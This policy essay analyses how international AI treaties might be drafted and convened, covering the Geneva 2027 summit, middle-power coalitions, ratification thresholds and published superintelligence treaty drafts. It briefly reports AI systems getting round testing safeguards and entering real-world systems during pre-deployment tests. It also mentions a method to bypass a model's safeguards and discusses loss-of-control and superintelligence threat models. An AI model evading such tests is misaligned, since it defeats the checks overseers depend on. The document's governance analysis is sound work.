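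Each host in the AI summit series has influenced its summit's focus. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes a focus on existential risk at Bletchley, economic and social impact in Paris, and development in New Delhi. Swiss aims seem to have become more modest since Geneva was announced as the 2027 host. In February, President Guy Parmelin said the summit would concentrate on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from August, instead names "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" as the aim and does not mention international law.

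The organisers had sought outside views in the meantime. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) draws on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, without attributing comments to individual contributors. More consultations, called "Road to Geneva", will run until the summit. If the Swiss want a serious text, they will have to draft it during these months, because the two-day summit in June will leave no time to do so.

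Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. Running a scientific institution that many governments fund and no single one controls is useful preparation for discussing shared AI testing. Politics still affected her work there, as when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, expects it to succeed despite the rather small budget. Sponsors will help pay, but the government says they will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome. The government could make that promise easier to believe by publishing what each AI company gives.

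### Whether the summit could open treaty talks

International law does not require treaty talks to go through the UN. Switzerland called the 1949 diplomatic conference that adopted the four Geneva Conventions on the laws of war. About sixty governments negotiated from April to August, starting from drafts that the Red Cross had spent years preparing.

The 2027 summit will last two days, and the Swiss government has not announced a draft treaty for it. Companies, researchers and campaigners will attend alongside governments. Such a meeting can be expected to produce a political declaration at most, but a declaration can still help start negotiations. If the signatories promised to begin talks on incident reporting in a named forum by a named date, that promise would effectively be a negotiating mandate. It would not bind anyone who declined to sign, and the present US government probably would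 not sign.

The Swiss could get more support for a paragraph in which governments asked the General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee. A government unsure about a treaty might agree to this, since it could still vote against the committee in the Assembly. The timing would also suit such a request, because the second Global Dialogue meets in New York seven weeks before the summit and the Assembly will review its digital commitments during the session that opens in September 2027.

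### Doubts about the Swiss claim

In February 2022 Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. The law of neutrality allows economic sanctions, and Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, which annoyed several Western governments. Russia nonetheless stopped treating the country as neutral. That August it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, as Switzerland has done for the United States in Iran since 1980. Legal neutrality does not help a mediator if one side no longer believes the mediator is neutral.

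China's opinion matters more for an AI treaty. China stayed away from the Ukraine peace summit that Switzerland hosted in June 2024 without inviting Russia, but sent He Lifeng to Geneva for the tariff talks in May 2025. Chinese officials apparently judge a meeting in Switzerland by its purpose and guest list. They would probably attend a technical discussion of incidents and avoid a summit that seemed designed to criticise China.

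Swiss ministers have also taken sides on some of the questions a chair would have to settle. At the Global Dialogue in July, Rösti spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026 and which does not include China. He wanted AI to be firmly anchored in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In February, Parmelin had urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few big powers would not control the technology. Many countries would agree with both ministers, but a chair who repeated these views would find it harder to write a preamble acceptable to China or a limit acceptable to American companies.

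The United States can also put pressure on Switzerland. In August 2025 it put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and it didn't agree to cut the rate to 15% until November. Swiss officials would remember the tariff if Washington complained about a draft.

Geneva's services are under strain too. The UN was so short of cash that it closed the Palais des Nations, its Geneva headquarters, for about three weeks around New Year 2024. In 2025 it began planning to cut about a fifth of its secretariat posts and move some jobs from Geneva and New York to cheaper cities. The Swiss government responded with 269 million francs to support Geneva as a host city, about 45 times the cost of the AI summit. Switzerland can replace meeting rooms more easily than experienced UN lawyers and interpreters, whom small delegations particularly need.

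Switzerland's technical capacity is modest but useful. In September 2025 its two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which implies roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far from the frontier, but its researchers could still tell a Swiss penholder what training logs contain and whether a developer's objection to a clause was plausible. The penholder would have to rely on institutes in other countries to test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons.

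### Small states that have led UN work on AI

Several countries smaller or poorer than Switzerland have already run parts of the UN's work on AI.

| State | Role | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, with Spain | Led the 2025 talks on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A resolution that passed without a vote |
| El Salvador and Estonia | Co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in 2026 | An 18-page summary that states did not negotiate |
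| Barbados, with the UN | Hosted the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 | Calls to action, but no negotiated text |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis, with South Korea | Will co-chair the second Global Dialogue in 2027 | Consultations on common priorities still to complete |

Of the small states, Costa Rica has the best claim to have drafted an international text on AI. In November 2024, the president of the General Assembly chose its ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, and Spain's, Héctor Gómez Hernández, to co-facilitate consultations on the AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in the consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* lists the texts they published: an outline in February 2025, a zero draft in March and three revisions by late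 June. In a letter to delegations, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) explained that the second revision combined states' edits with their own "bridging proposals" where states disagreed. These proposals gave the two ambassadors their best opportunity to shape the text.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández also controlled the pace. On 17 July they put a fourth revision under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. A large mission could have lawyers check the new wording overnight, but a mission of three people might let it pass. The procedure is common at the UN and stops talks from dragging on. An AI treaty would need a longer deadline, because delegations would have to ask engineers at home what a changed threshold meant.

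The ambassadors' third revision would have given two diplomats a mandate to prepare a separate resolution on AI governance, though not a treaty, before the UN General Assembly's 2027 review, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly adopted a weaker version, which asks the 2027 co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings".

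López and Tammsaar, the co-chairs of the first Dialogue, had an easier task because they did not have to broker a text. They chose the main topics and ran months of consultations, which is useful experience for a convenor. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets their appointment as a move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. This interpretation is only partly convincing, since Estonia belongs to both the EU and NATO.

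The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists their successors as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, who will have to get governments to agree on wording. Both may need to work to gain China's confidence, because South Korea is an American ally and Saint Kitts and Nevis recognises Taiwan. If China and the United States still accept the chairs' wording on priorities, that will show that diplomatic ties need not disqualify a chair.

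Barbados hosted the Bridgetown summit without trying to draft rules. Before the summit, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the proposed risk framework that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He wanted countries to use it when building their own safety systems. Gill also cited World Bank figures showing 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Many countries would fail to meet a treaty requirement to report incidents within 72 hours unless somebody paid for such teams. Xinhua reported that the summit closed with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

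Barbados has had more success with specific clauses than with summits. After a debt restructuring in 2018, it added terms to its bonds that let it delay payments after a natural disaster. Prime Minister Mia Mottley then campaigned for other lenders to offer such terms, and in 2023 the World Bank announced similar pauses for vulnerable countries. Barbados could do the same with Mottley's AI "kill switch" by writing one into a government contract for an AI model and publishing the wording.

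The UN's habit of pairing a developed country with a developing one looks sensible for a treaty committee. Switzerland and Costa Rica, for instance, could co-chair one in Geneva. Each would have to approve the other's compromises, which would make it harder for either to bias the text. Costa Rica would also bring experience of drafting for the whole UN membership, which Switzerland did not gain from Schneider's committee. Two chairs would take longer to produce each revision, and a government could try to play them against each other, so they would need a joint staff and a rule that both see every confidential proposal.

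## A middle-power draft without the United States and China

A treaty committee under Swiss and Costa Rican chairs would still need the United States and China to take part. Middle powers, countries that have diplomatic, economic or technical influence but do not lead in frontier AI, could instead write a treaty among themselves and let the United States and China join later. Countries negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines this way. In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the drafts, Norway hosted the final talks and a South African diplomat chaired them. In December 1997, 122 states signed, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

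The landmine ban could do some good without the great powers because many of its members had mines to destroy. The members of a middle-power AI treaty would have hardly any frontier models to give up, so they could reduce the danger only by changing what American and Chinese companies do. Their credibility as drafters therefore depends on leverage, the ability to make outsiders worse off for ignoring the rules.

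### The September call

The closest thing to a middle-power coalition is the group of leaders behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message and got a reply within ten minutes. The leaders make three requests, each to a different audience.

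The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Testing is mandatory only if a law requires it, so governments would have to act on this request too. The leaders mention AI systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems, but their request wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A developer could test every model before deployment and still cause such a breach during the tests, as OpenAI did.

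The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". A drafter could turn these requests into treaty duties without the United States or China, because members can share their own reports and open their own testing laboratories to one another. But poorer countries have also asked for computing power and technology transfer, and the leaders offer neither.

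Finally, they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last idea is the most original. A model that crossed a threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a ban, so a reluctant government might accept it. The drafter would have to settle who decides that a model has crossed a threshold and how soon states must meet. Verification would be much harder, because inspectors would need to enter laboratories in countries that had not joined.

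At the launch, the President of Finland's website listed 22 names from 20 countries, because Finland had two signatories and one name was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, either because another leader had joined or because Finland was counted twice.

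Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing from the call. South Korea and every Latin American country were also missing, and only two African countries took part. Eight of the EU's 27 members endorsed the call, and von der Leyen's endorsement does not commit the others. Even so, the group is more varied than a list of American allies. Brookings points out that Kazakhstan, for example, has joined both China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led Pax Silica.

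### What changed in Paris

Seven weeks later, three of the missing governments joined the Paris declaration. The list that Government.nl published on 10 November names nine governments. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also endorsed the call, but France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had not. The wider group accepted weaker wording than the call's on most points.

| Point | September call | Paris declaration |
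|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access" to assess risks | Developers' support "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Shared reporting, plus a common classification and early warning signs |
| International body | Explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
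| Companies | Did not sign | Signed alongside governments |

The exception is the paragraph on incidents, where the Paris signatories say they want to share information on "material precursor signals of serious harm". A drafter could use that phrase to bring near misses into the reporting clause. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be particularly useful to governments with no laboratories to inspect, since an engineer in San Francisco may know things that a Norwegian official cannot find out. Norway can offer that engineer a confidential channel, but not much protection from dismissal.

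Nine companies are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The two most important are OpenAI and Anthropic, which accepted a text their government had not signed. Middle powers could therefore get some commitments from American developers without waiting for the US government, at least while those commitments are undemanding.

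The organisers carelessly published inconsistent versions of the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, four civil society groups and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". This difference hardly matters in a declaration, but in a treaty it could lead governments to spend years disputing whether Canada had agreed to inspections. Treaties avoid the problem by naming a depositary, which keeps the authentic text and the list of parties.

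There has been little follow-up. The signatories promised a "structured framework for cooperation" but named no secretariat, deadline or next meeting. Canada said the text was open to new endorsements, and it seems to have gained some, since Macron counted 18 leaders later in November.

### Norway, Finland, Canada and France as organisers

Norway has the best record of making treaties without the great powers. Besides its part in the landmine ban, it led the talks that banned cluster munitions in 2008. It also seems likely to keep working on AI, since Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier safety will be Norway's main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Norway has no leading AI developer, but it has a financial interest in the industry through its sovereign wealth fund, which is worth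 about $2 trillion and has large holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company. China also froze political contacts with Norway for six years after a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo.

Norway lacks technical capacity and is trying to get help from Britain. On 12 November it signed the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under which the British AI Security Institute and the government body AI Norway intend to share testing methods. The two governments also want their international initiatives to reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations, but it links Norway to a country that did not join Norway's call. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to cooperate more in this way.

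Finland's main asset is its president's access to Washington. Stubb played golf with Trump in March 2025 and the two have spoken often since. Finland also shows how a treaty without the great powers can lose members. It left the landmine ban in January 2026 because Russia had never joined and Finnish commanders wanted mines to defend the border. Estonia and Latvia, which also endorsed the September call, had left two weeks earlier. If China or the United States seemed to be gaining a military advantage from AI, members of an AI treaty might leave it for the same reason.

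Carney has made cooperation among middle powers central to Canadian foreign policy. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he said that such countries had to act together or they would be "on the menu", and proposed different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wants a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. But the United States and China both belong to that board, and it would have achieved far less without US financial regulators. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) shows that he was still raising the issue in November.

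Canada has more technical capacity than the two Nordic countries, with an AI safety institute, its own AI developer (Cohere) and a strong research community. It is also the most exposed of the four to American pressure, because it sends around three quarters of its goods exports to the United States. When Carney struck a limited trade deal with China in January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs of 100%. Canada's record on binding rules is mixed. In 2024 it was one of five states that threatened not to sign a Council of Europe convention if it applied to companies.

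France is the best convenor of the four, as its presidency of the Security Council showed in September, but its aims have changed. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed its February 2025 summit statement, which dealt mainly with open, inclusive and sustainable AI. Macron used that summit to announce €109 billion of planned investment in France. By November 2026 he was asking developers for shutdown mechanisms. The change may be sincere, because the danger had become more obvious, but France still has an AI company, Mistral, to protect. In 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Macron must also leave office in May 2027, and his successor may not care about the subject.

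Norway would therefore be the best sponsor and host, with Canada supplying much of the technical help. But because both belong to NATO, neither would be a convincing lead drafter for a text meant to win over China later. Singapore and Kenya also endorsed the call, and either would raise less suspicion.

### The access cut of June 2026

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5 on 2 June 2026. The model can find flaws in critical software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) reported that the order also covered Fable 5, the version on general sale, and applied to Anthropic's own foreign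 employees. US officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

The US government lifted the order on 1 July. American customers had lost access to the models too, but other governments learned from the order that an official in Washington could switch off part of their cyber defences without giving them a reason.

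This is a strong motive to act, though not necessarily to write a safety treaty. Governments that fear losing control of AI want developers to slow down or accept inspection, while those that fear losing access to it want a supply that nobody can cut off, which may mean building frontier models themselves. Members of the same coalition can hold both fears, and each of the two main proposals for middle powers is based on one of them.

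### How much leverage there is

The most discussed leverage is over chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German optics. Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If all four countries stopped selling, they could eventually slow every frontier developer.

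Withholding machines would take effect slowly, because factories would keep making chips with the ones they already have. ASML also depends on the United States for the light sources in its best machines, which come from San Diego, and American rules already reach some foreign equipment that uses American technology. Brookings expects that Washington would answer even a mild collective effort by restricting chips, tightening cloud contracts or using its security relationships. It advises middle powers not to treat their place in the supply chain as a weapon. They have little left to threaten China with, since the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its best machines there. Neither Japan nor South Korea endorsed the September call.

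Markets are easier to use because a government can set conditions for selling AI in its own country without anyone's cooperation, and developers need customers to recover their costs. If the coalition's members all required the same tests before sale, a company would find it cheaper to pass them once than to leave every market. It might still leave a small one. In 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and the EU is a far larger market than Canada or Norway. Conditions of sale are also nearly useless against open models, which people can download regardless of their government's rules.

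Talent gives middle powers the least leverage over a negotiation, because a democracy can attract its researchers home but cannot order them back. The June order temporarily barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, and some of them may have considered working elsewhere. Canada or France could offer them jobs, but that would help a rival laboratory more than a treaty.

### The proposal to deter superintelligence

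Some researchers who want to prevent superintelligence propose that middle powers use this leverage to deter anyone from building it, including their own allies. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Once a developer has automated AI research, its lead will keep growing. It will end up able to dominate every other country, unless it loses control of its systems first.
2. Middle powers cannot win this race, and none of them can stop it alone. One that sides with a superpower can only hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty, and the alliance does nothing to prevent a loss of control.
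3. Most middle powers therefore have an interest in stopping everyone.
4. Together they could make the attempt expensive. They would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, then move to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
5. If a treaty ties each penalty to a defined breach and all members act at once, outsiders will believe the threat and will have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.
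6. As the coalition grows, staying outside will cost more. At some point one superpower will prefer joining to isolation, and the other will follow.

The treaty would also let members claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research.

The first premise is the least certain. Leads in AI have so far been short, as the British institute's tests of open Chinese models showed. Supporters can answer that automated research would make leads last longer, and nobody can yet prove them wrong. A government can justify a modest precaution such as testing before sale without being sure of the premise, but it would need to be much surer to justify an embargo on the United States.

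The proposal is weakest at the fourth and fifth premises. Canada would have to cut off the United States, its main customer. Finland, Estonia and Latvia would have to break with the United States while relying on it to deter Russia. EU sanctions need unanimity, so a single member state could block a response that was meant to be automatic. A penalty in a treaty is not credible if the members would clearly rather break the treaty than apply it. The members would also have to know when a developer had crossed a line. Most of the evidence would be inside American and Chinese laboratories, and a mistaken accusation could start a trade war.

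The draft should omit the self-defence clause. The UN Charter recognises the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty among twenty countries cannot change what force they may lawfully use against a country that has not signed it. The proposal's supporters accept that the clause departs from established custom and argue that the stakes justify this. Even if they are right, the clause would deter the governments most likely to sponsor a treaty.

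A more modest treaty could work by letting members buy frontier AI services only from developers that had passed the treaty's tests, wherever those developers were based. An American company could comply even if its government never signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying substances. Both gave outsiders a commercial reason to join. The AI treaty would not deter a state determined to build superintelligence, but it would get outside testers into some of the leading laboratories.

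### The proposal to pool resources and build models

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want middle powers to develop frontier AI together. They argue that a country such as Sweden cannot sustain this work alone, because the chips, talent and data are concentrated in the United States and China. It can either depend on foreign models and risk being cut off again, or limit its use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. They propose a partnership in which each member contributes what it has. Sweden might offer low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others provide chips or specialised data. Members would be guaranteed access to the resulting models and would decide how to train and control them.

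The plan depends on distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on the same model. Until recently, a developer had to concentrate its chips and power supply in one place, and no European site could provide enough. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that nobody has shown the newest techniques to work at the scale of the largest frontier models, and that pooling chips does not increase the total number available. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing capacity in operation as the United States.

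Money is a larger obstacle. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's programme for large AI data centres aims for €30 billion of public and private money, about 5% as much. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even an independent model would run on hardware that the US government can restrict. Brookings therefore recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs and data but concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other uses where customers care who controls the system. Governments have begun to move in this direction. On 2 December the French presidency announced a European public-private initiative for "sovereign" AI research (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

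Pooling is a doubtful safety measure. It would add another developer to the race, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. Its members would be under pressure to show results for their money. Distributed training would also make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer assume that a frontier training run needs one very large site.

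The partnership would do more to improve its members' drafting skills. Their officials would see training logs and failed tests themselves, so they would not have to rely on a company's claims about what they could require in a reporting clause. But the members would also have their own developer to protect, and American officials would notice if they set a threshold just above their own model's abilities.

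The two proposals also conflict, because a strict deterrence treaty would forbid a pooled project from reaching the most dangerous capabilities. A coalition that wanted both would have to open its own laboratory to inspection before asking others to do the same. That would be expensive, but it would let the members test their inspection rules on a real developer and publish what went wrong.

### How many ratifications, and whose

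Suppose the coalition drafted a treaty that obliged members to report serious incidents, require tests before frontier models are sold, and stop selling chip-making equipment to countries whose developers ignored the tests. The drafter would also have to write an entry-into-force clause, and the precedents for that clause conflict.

The landmine ban required ratification by any 40 states. It reached that number within ten months of the signing ceremony and entered into force on 1 March 1999. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The deterrence proposal would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

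The table applies the two clauses that do not name particular states to three possible groups. The shares are rough calculations from 2025 figures.

| If these ratified | States | World GDP | World population | Any 40 states? | 20% of both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The September call's 20 countries | 20 | 15% | 6% | No | No |
| Those and the rest of the EU | 39 | 25% | 9% | No | No |
| Those, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK | 42 | 32% | 12% | Yes | No |

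The coalition is rich enough, but to reach 20% of the world's people it would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria. This requirement would usefully force the coalition to offer those countries something before the treaty could take effect, but it would also in practice give India a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar clause, based on rich countries' emissions. When the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which delayed until 2004 and in the meantime won European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

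If a clause counts states, the drafter should specify that the EU's ratification counts once for each of its member states. Those states probably could not ratify the testing duty on their own, because it overlaps with the AI Act, so the EU would have to join on their behalf. If its ratification counted as one, as it does in the Council of Europe's AI convention, the largest group in the table would shrink from 42 parties to 16.

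The nuclear test ban treaty has done some good without entering into force, since its organisation built a worldwide monitoring network and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But the United States and China had signed it and stopped testing. If an AI treaty required both powers to ratify it before it entered into force, and they had neither signed it nor helped to write it, it would stay out of force without doing similar good.

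The best solution is probably to have the duties take effect at different times. Incident reporting and testing could begin after any 20 ratifications, with the EU counted as 27, so the EU alone could trigger them. The ban on equipment sales would begin only after the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had all ratified. None of the three would have to face American retaliation alone, although Washington would know which governments to press. If one of them gave in, the reporting and testing duties would continue.

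The treaty should also make it easy for the two powers to join. China seems more likely to join first, since *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight within the UN. If it did, American officials might treat the treaty as a Chinese project, so the coalition should invite both countries on the same day and on the same terms. The coalition should also decide beforehand what states that join later may renegotiate, since rewriting the law of the sea treaty's mining rules did not persuade the United States to join. It could let these states reopen the technical annexes, which will need frequent revision anyway, but not the treaty's duties until they have ratified it.

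## Civil society groups and AI companies as authors of draft text

A coalition of middle powers could start from existing proposals instead of writing a treaty from scratch. Researchers have published two complete treaty texts on superintelligence and the outline of a broader convention, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have told governments what international rules they want. Anyone can write such a text, but only a state can propose it in negotiations, defend it and decide which parts to trade away.

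### How an outside draft enters negotiations

Researchers, campaigners and companies can often attend treaty talks and sometimes speak at them, but they cannot vote or formally propose wording, so they need a government's help to get their drafts considered. The most direct route is for a state to submit the text under its own name. In 1980 Costa Rica did this with a protocol on preventing torture by inspecting prisons. The idea came from the Swiss banker Jean-Jacques Gautier, and campaigners and lawyers had drafted the text. The UN General Assembly adopted a much-changed version in 2002.

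A state's sponsorship of a draft does not guarantee that anyone will negotiate from it. Lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote a model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica circulated at the UN in 1997, but no talks followed. When states negotiated a nuclear ban twenty years later, a Costa Rican diplomat chaired the talks and produced a different, much shorter draft.

Outside groups' text can also enter a negotiation less visibly. A chair can copy a clause without naming its source, which helps if the author is controversial. A government can also bring the authors onto its own team. In the climate talks of the 1990s, lawyers from a London foundation advised small island states and helped write their proposals. Barbados could use AI researchers in the same way.

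Outside authors lose control of their draft, whichever route it takes. A sponsor may give up a clause that several others depend on, so outside authors should mark these dependencies clearly.

### Two treaties to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Four MIRI researchers published one version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. A closely related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Tentative Draft* admits that its writers are not well versed in international law. Both texts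 have 15 articles and share most of their obligations.

Article IV contains the central duty, which is to ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Parties would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations, and developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and get approval. These limits would apply to many models besides the most advanced ones. Apertus, the Swiss public model, took roughly six times as much computation as the ban allows, so Swiss universities could not train another like it.

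Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in two years would match a run today that uses nine times as much computation. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make AI more capable or efficient, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered data centres. The pooled project that some Europeans want depends on such distributed training, so it would probably be illegal.

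Under Article V, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a site that inspectors monitor. This threshold fits the main training limit well, because 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. It fits the limit on further training less well, because the same unmonitored chips could exceed 10²³ operations in about ten weeks.

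The definition in Article II is worth copying. It describes superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. But it also treats unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to count operations. The British campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence need a rule of this kind.

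The verification provisions are also far more specific than those in any government's text on AI. Inspectors could install cameras and power meters at declared sites, rerun samples of the sites' computing work on their own machines, and interview researchers. Governments would share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The If Anyone Builds It version would require a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

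The two versions differ most over who would be in charge. Scher and colleagues give control to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run above 10²² operations. A Kenyan university would therefore need their approval to train a model with slightly more than a hundredth of the banned amount of computation. The council could also amend the agreement without the other parties' consent, and either member could apparently block a finding that it had broken the rules.

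The If Anyone Builds It version has a 15-member council instead. The Security Council's five permanent members would have guaranteed seats but no veto, and all the parties would elect the other ten. This council would be more legitimate by Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, because the states it governed could hold it to account. It would also be much harder to persuade the US government to accept it, since eight members could vote to send inspectors into an American laboratory.

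Both versions would allow parties to sabotage AI projects or, as a last resort, attack them, even in countries that never joined. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. This clause has the same legal weakness as the self-defence clause in the middle-power deterrence proposal. Scher and colleagues reply that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit its misuse, for example by requiring a public explanation of each attack. A sponsor would probably delete the clause anyway and rely on sanctions and export controls.

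Neither version has an entry-into-force clause, so a sponsor would also have to write one. The clause would determine when the deadline in *If Anyone Builds It* starts to run, since states have 120 days from entry into force to find their large chip clusters and move them to monitored sites.

No government appears to have taken up either text, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They describe a series of smaller steps that could lead to the full agreement, including secure communication between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles the first of these steps, although the two governments may well have come up with it independently.

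### An outline for a framework convention

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, is a broader and less finished proposal. It lists what a convention should contain but does not draft its articles. Parties would agree to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make major decisions about it together. Nine possible protocols would cover subjects such as access to AI, military uses and concentrations of power.

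The first protocol would deal with safety and sort AI systems into four tiers of rising global risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only an international laboratory could build systems with tolerable risk. Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until researchers had made them safer.

These tiers are easy to explain, but the boundaries between them would be hard to draw. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from long experience with pumps, valves and operators. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, and the paper recommends using the most cautious estimates for now. That would probably put many frontier models in the international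 laboratory's tier, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up their most valuable work.

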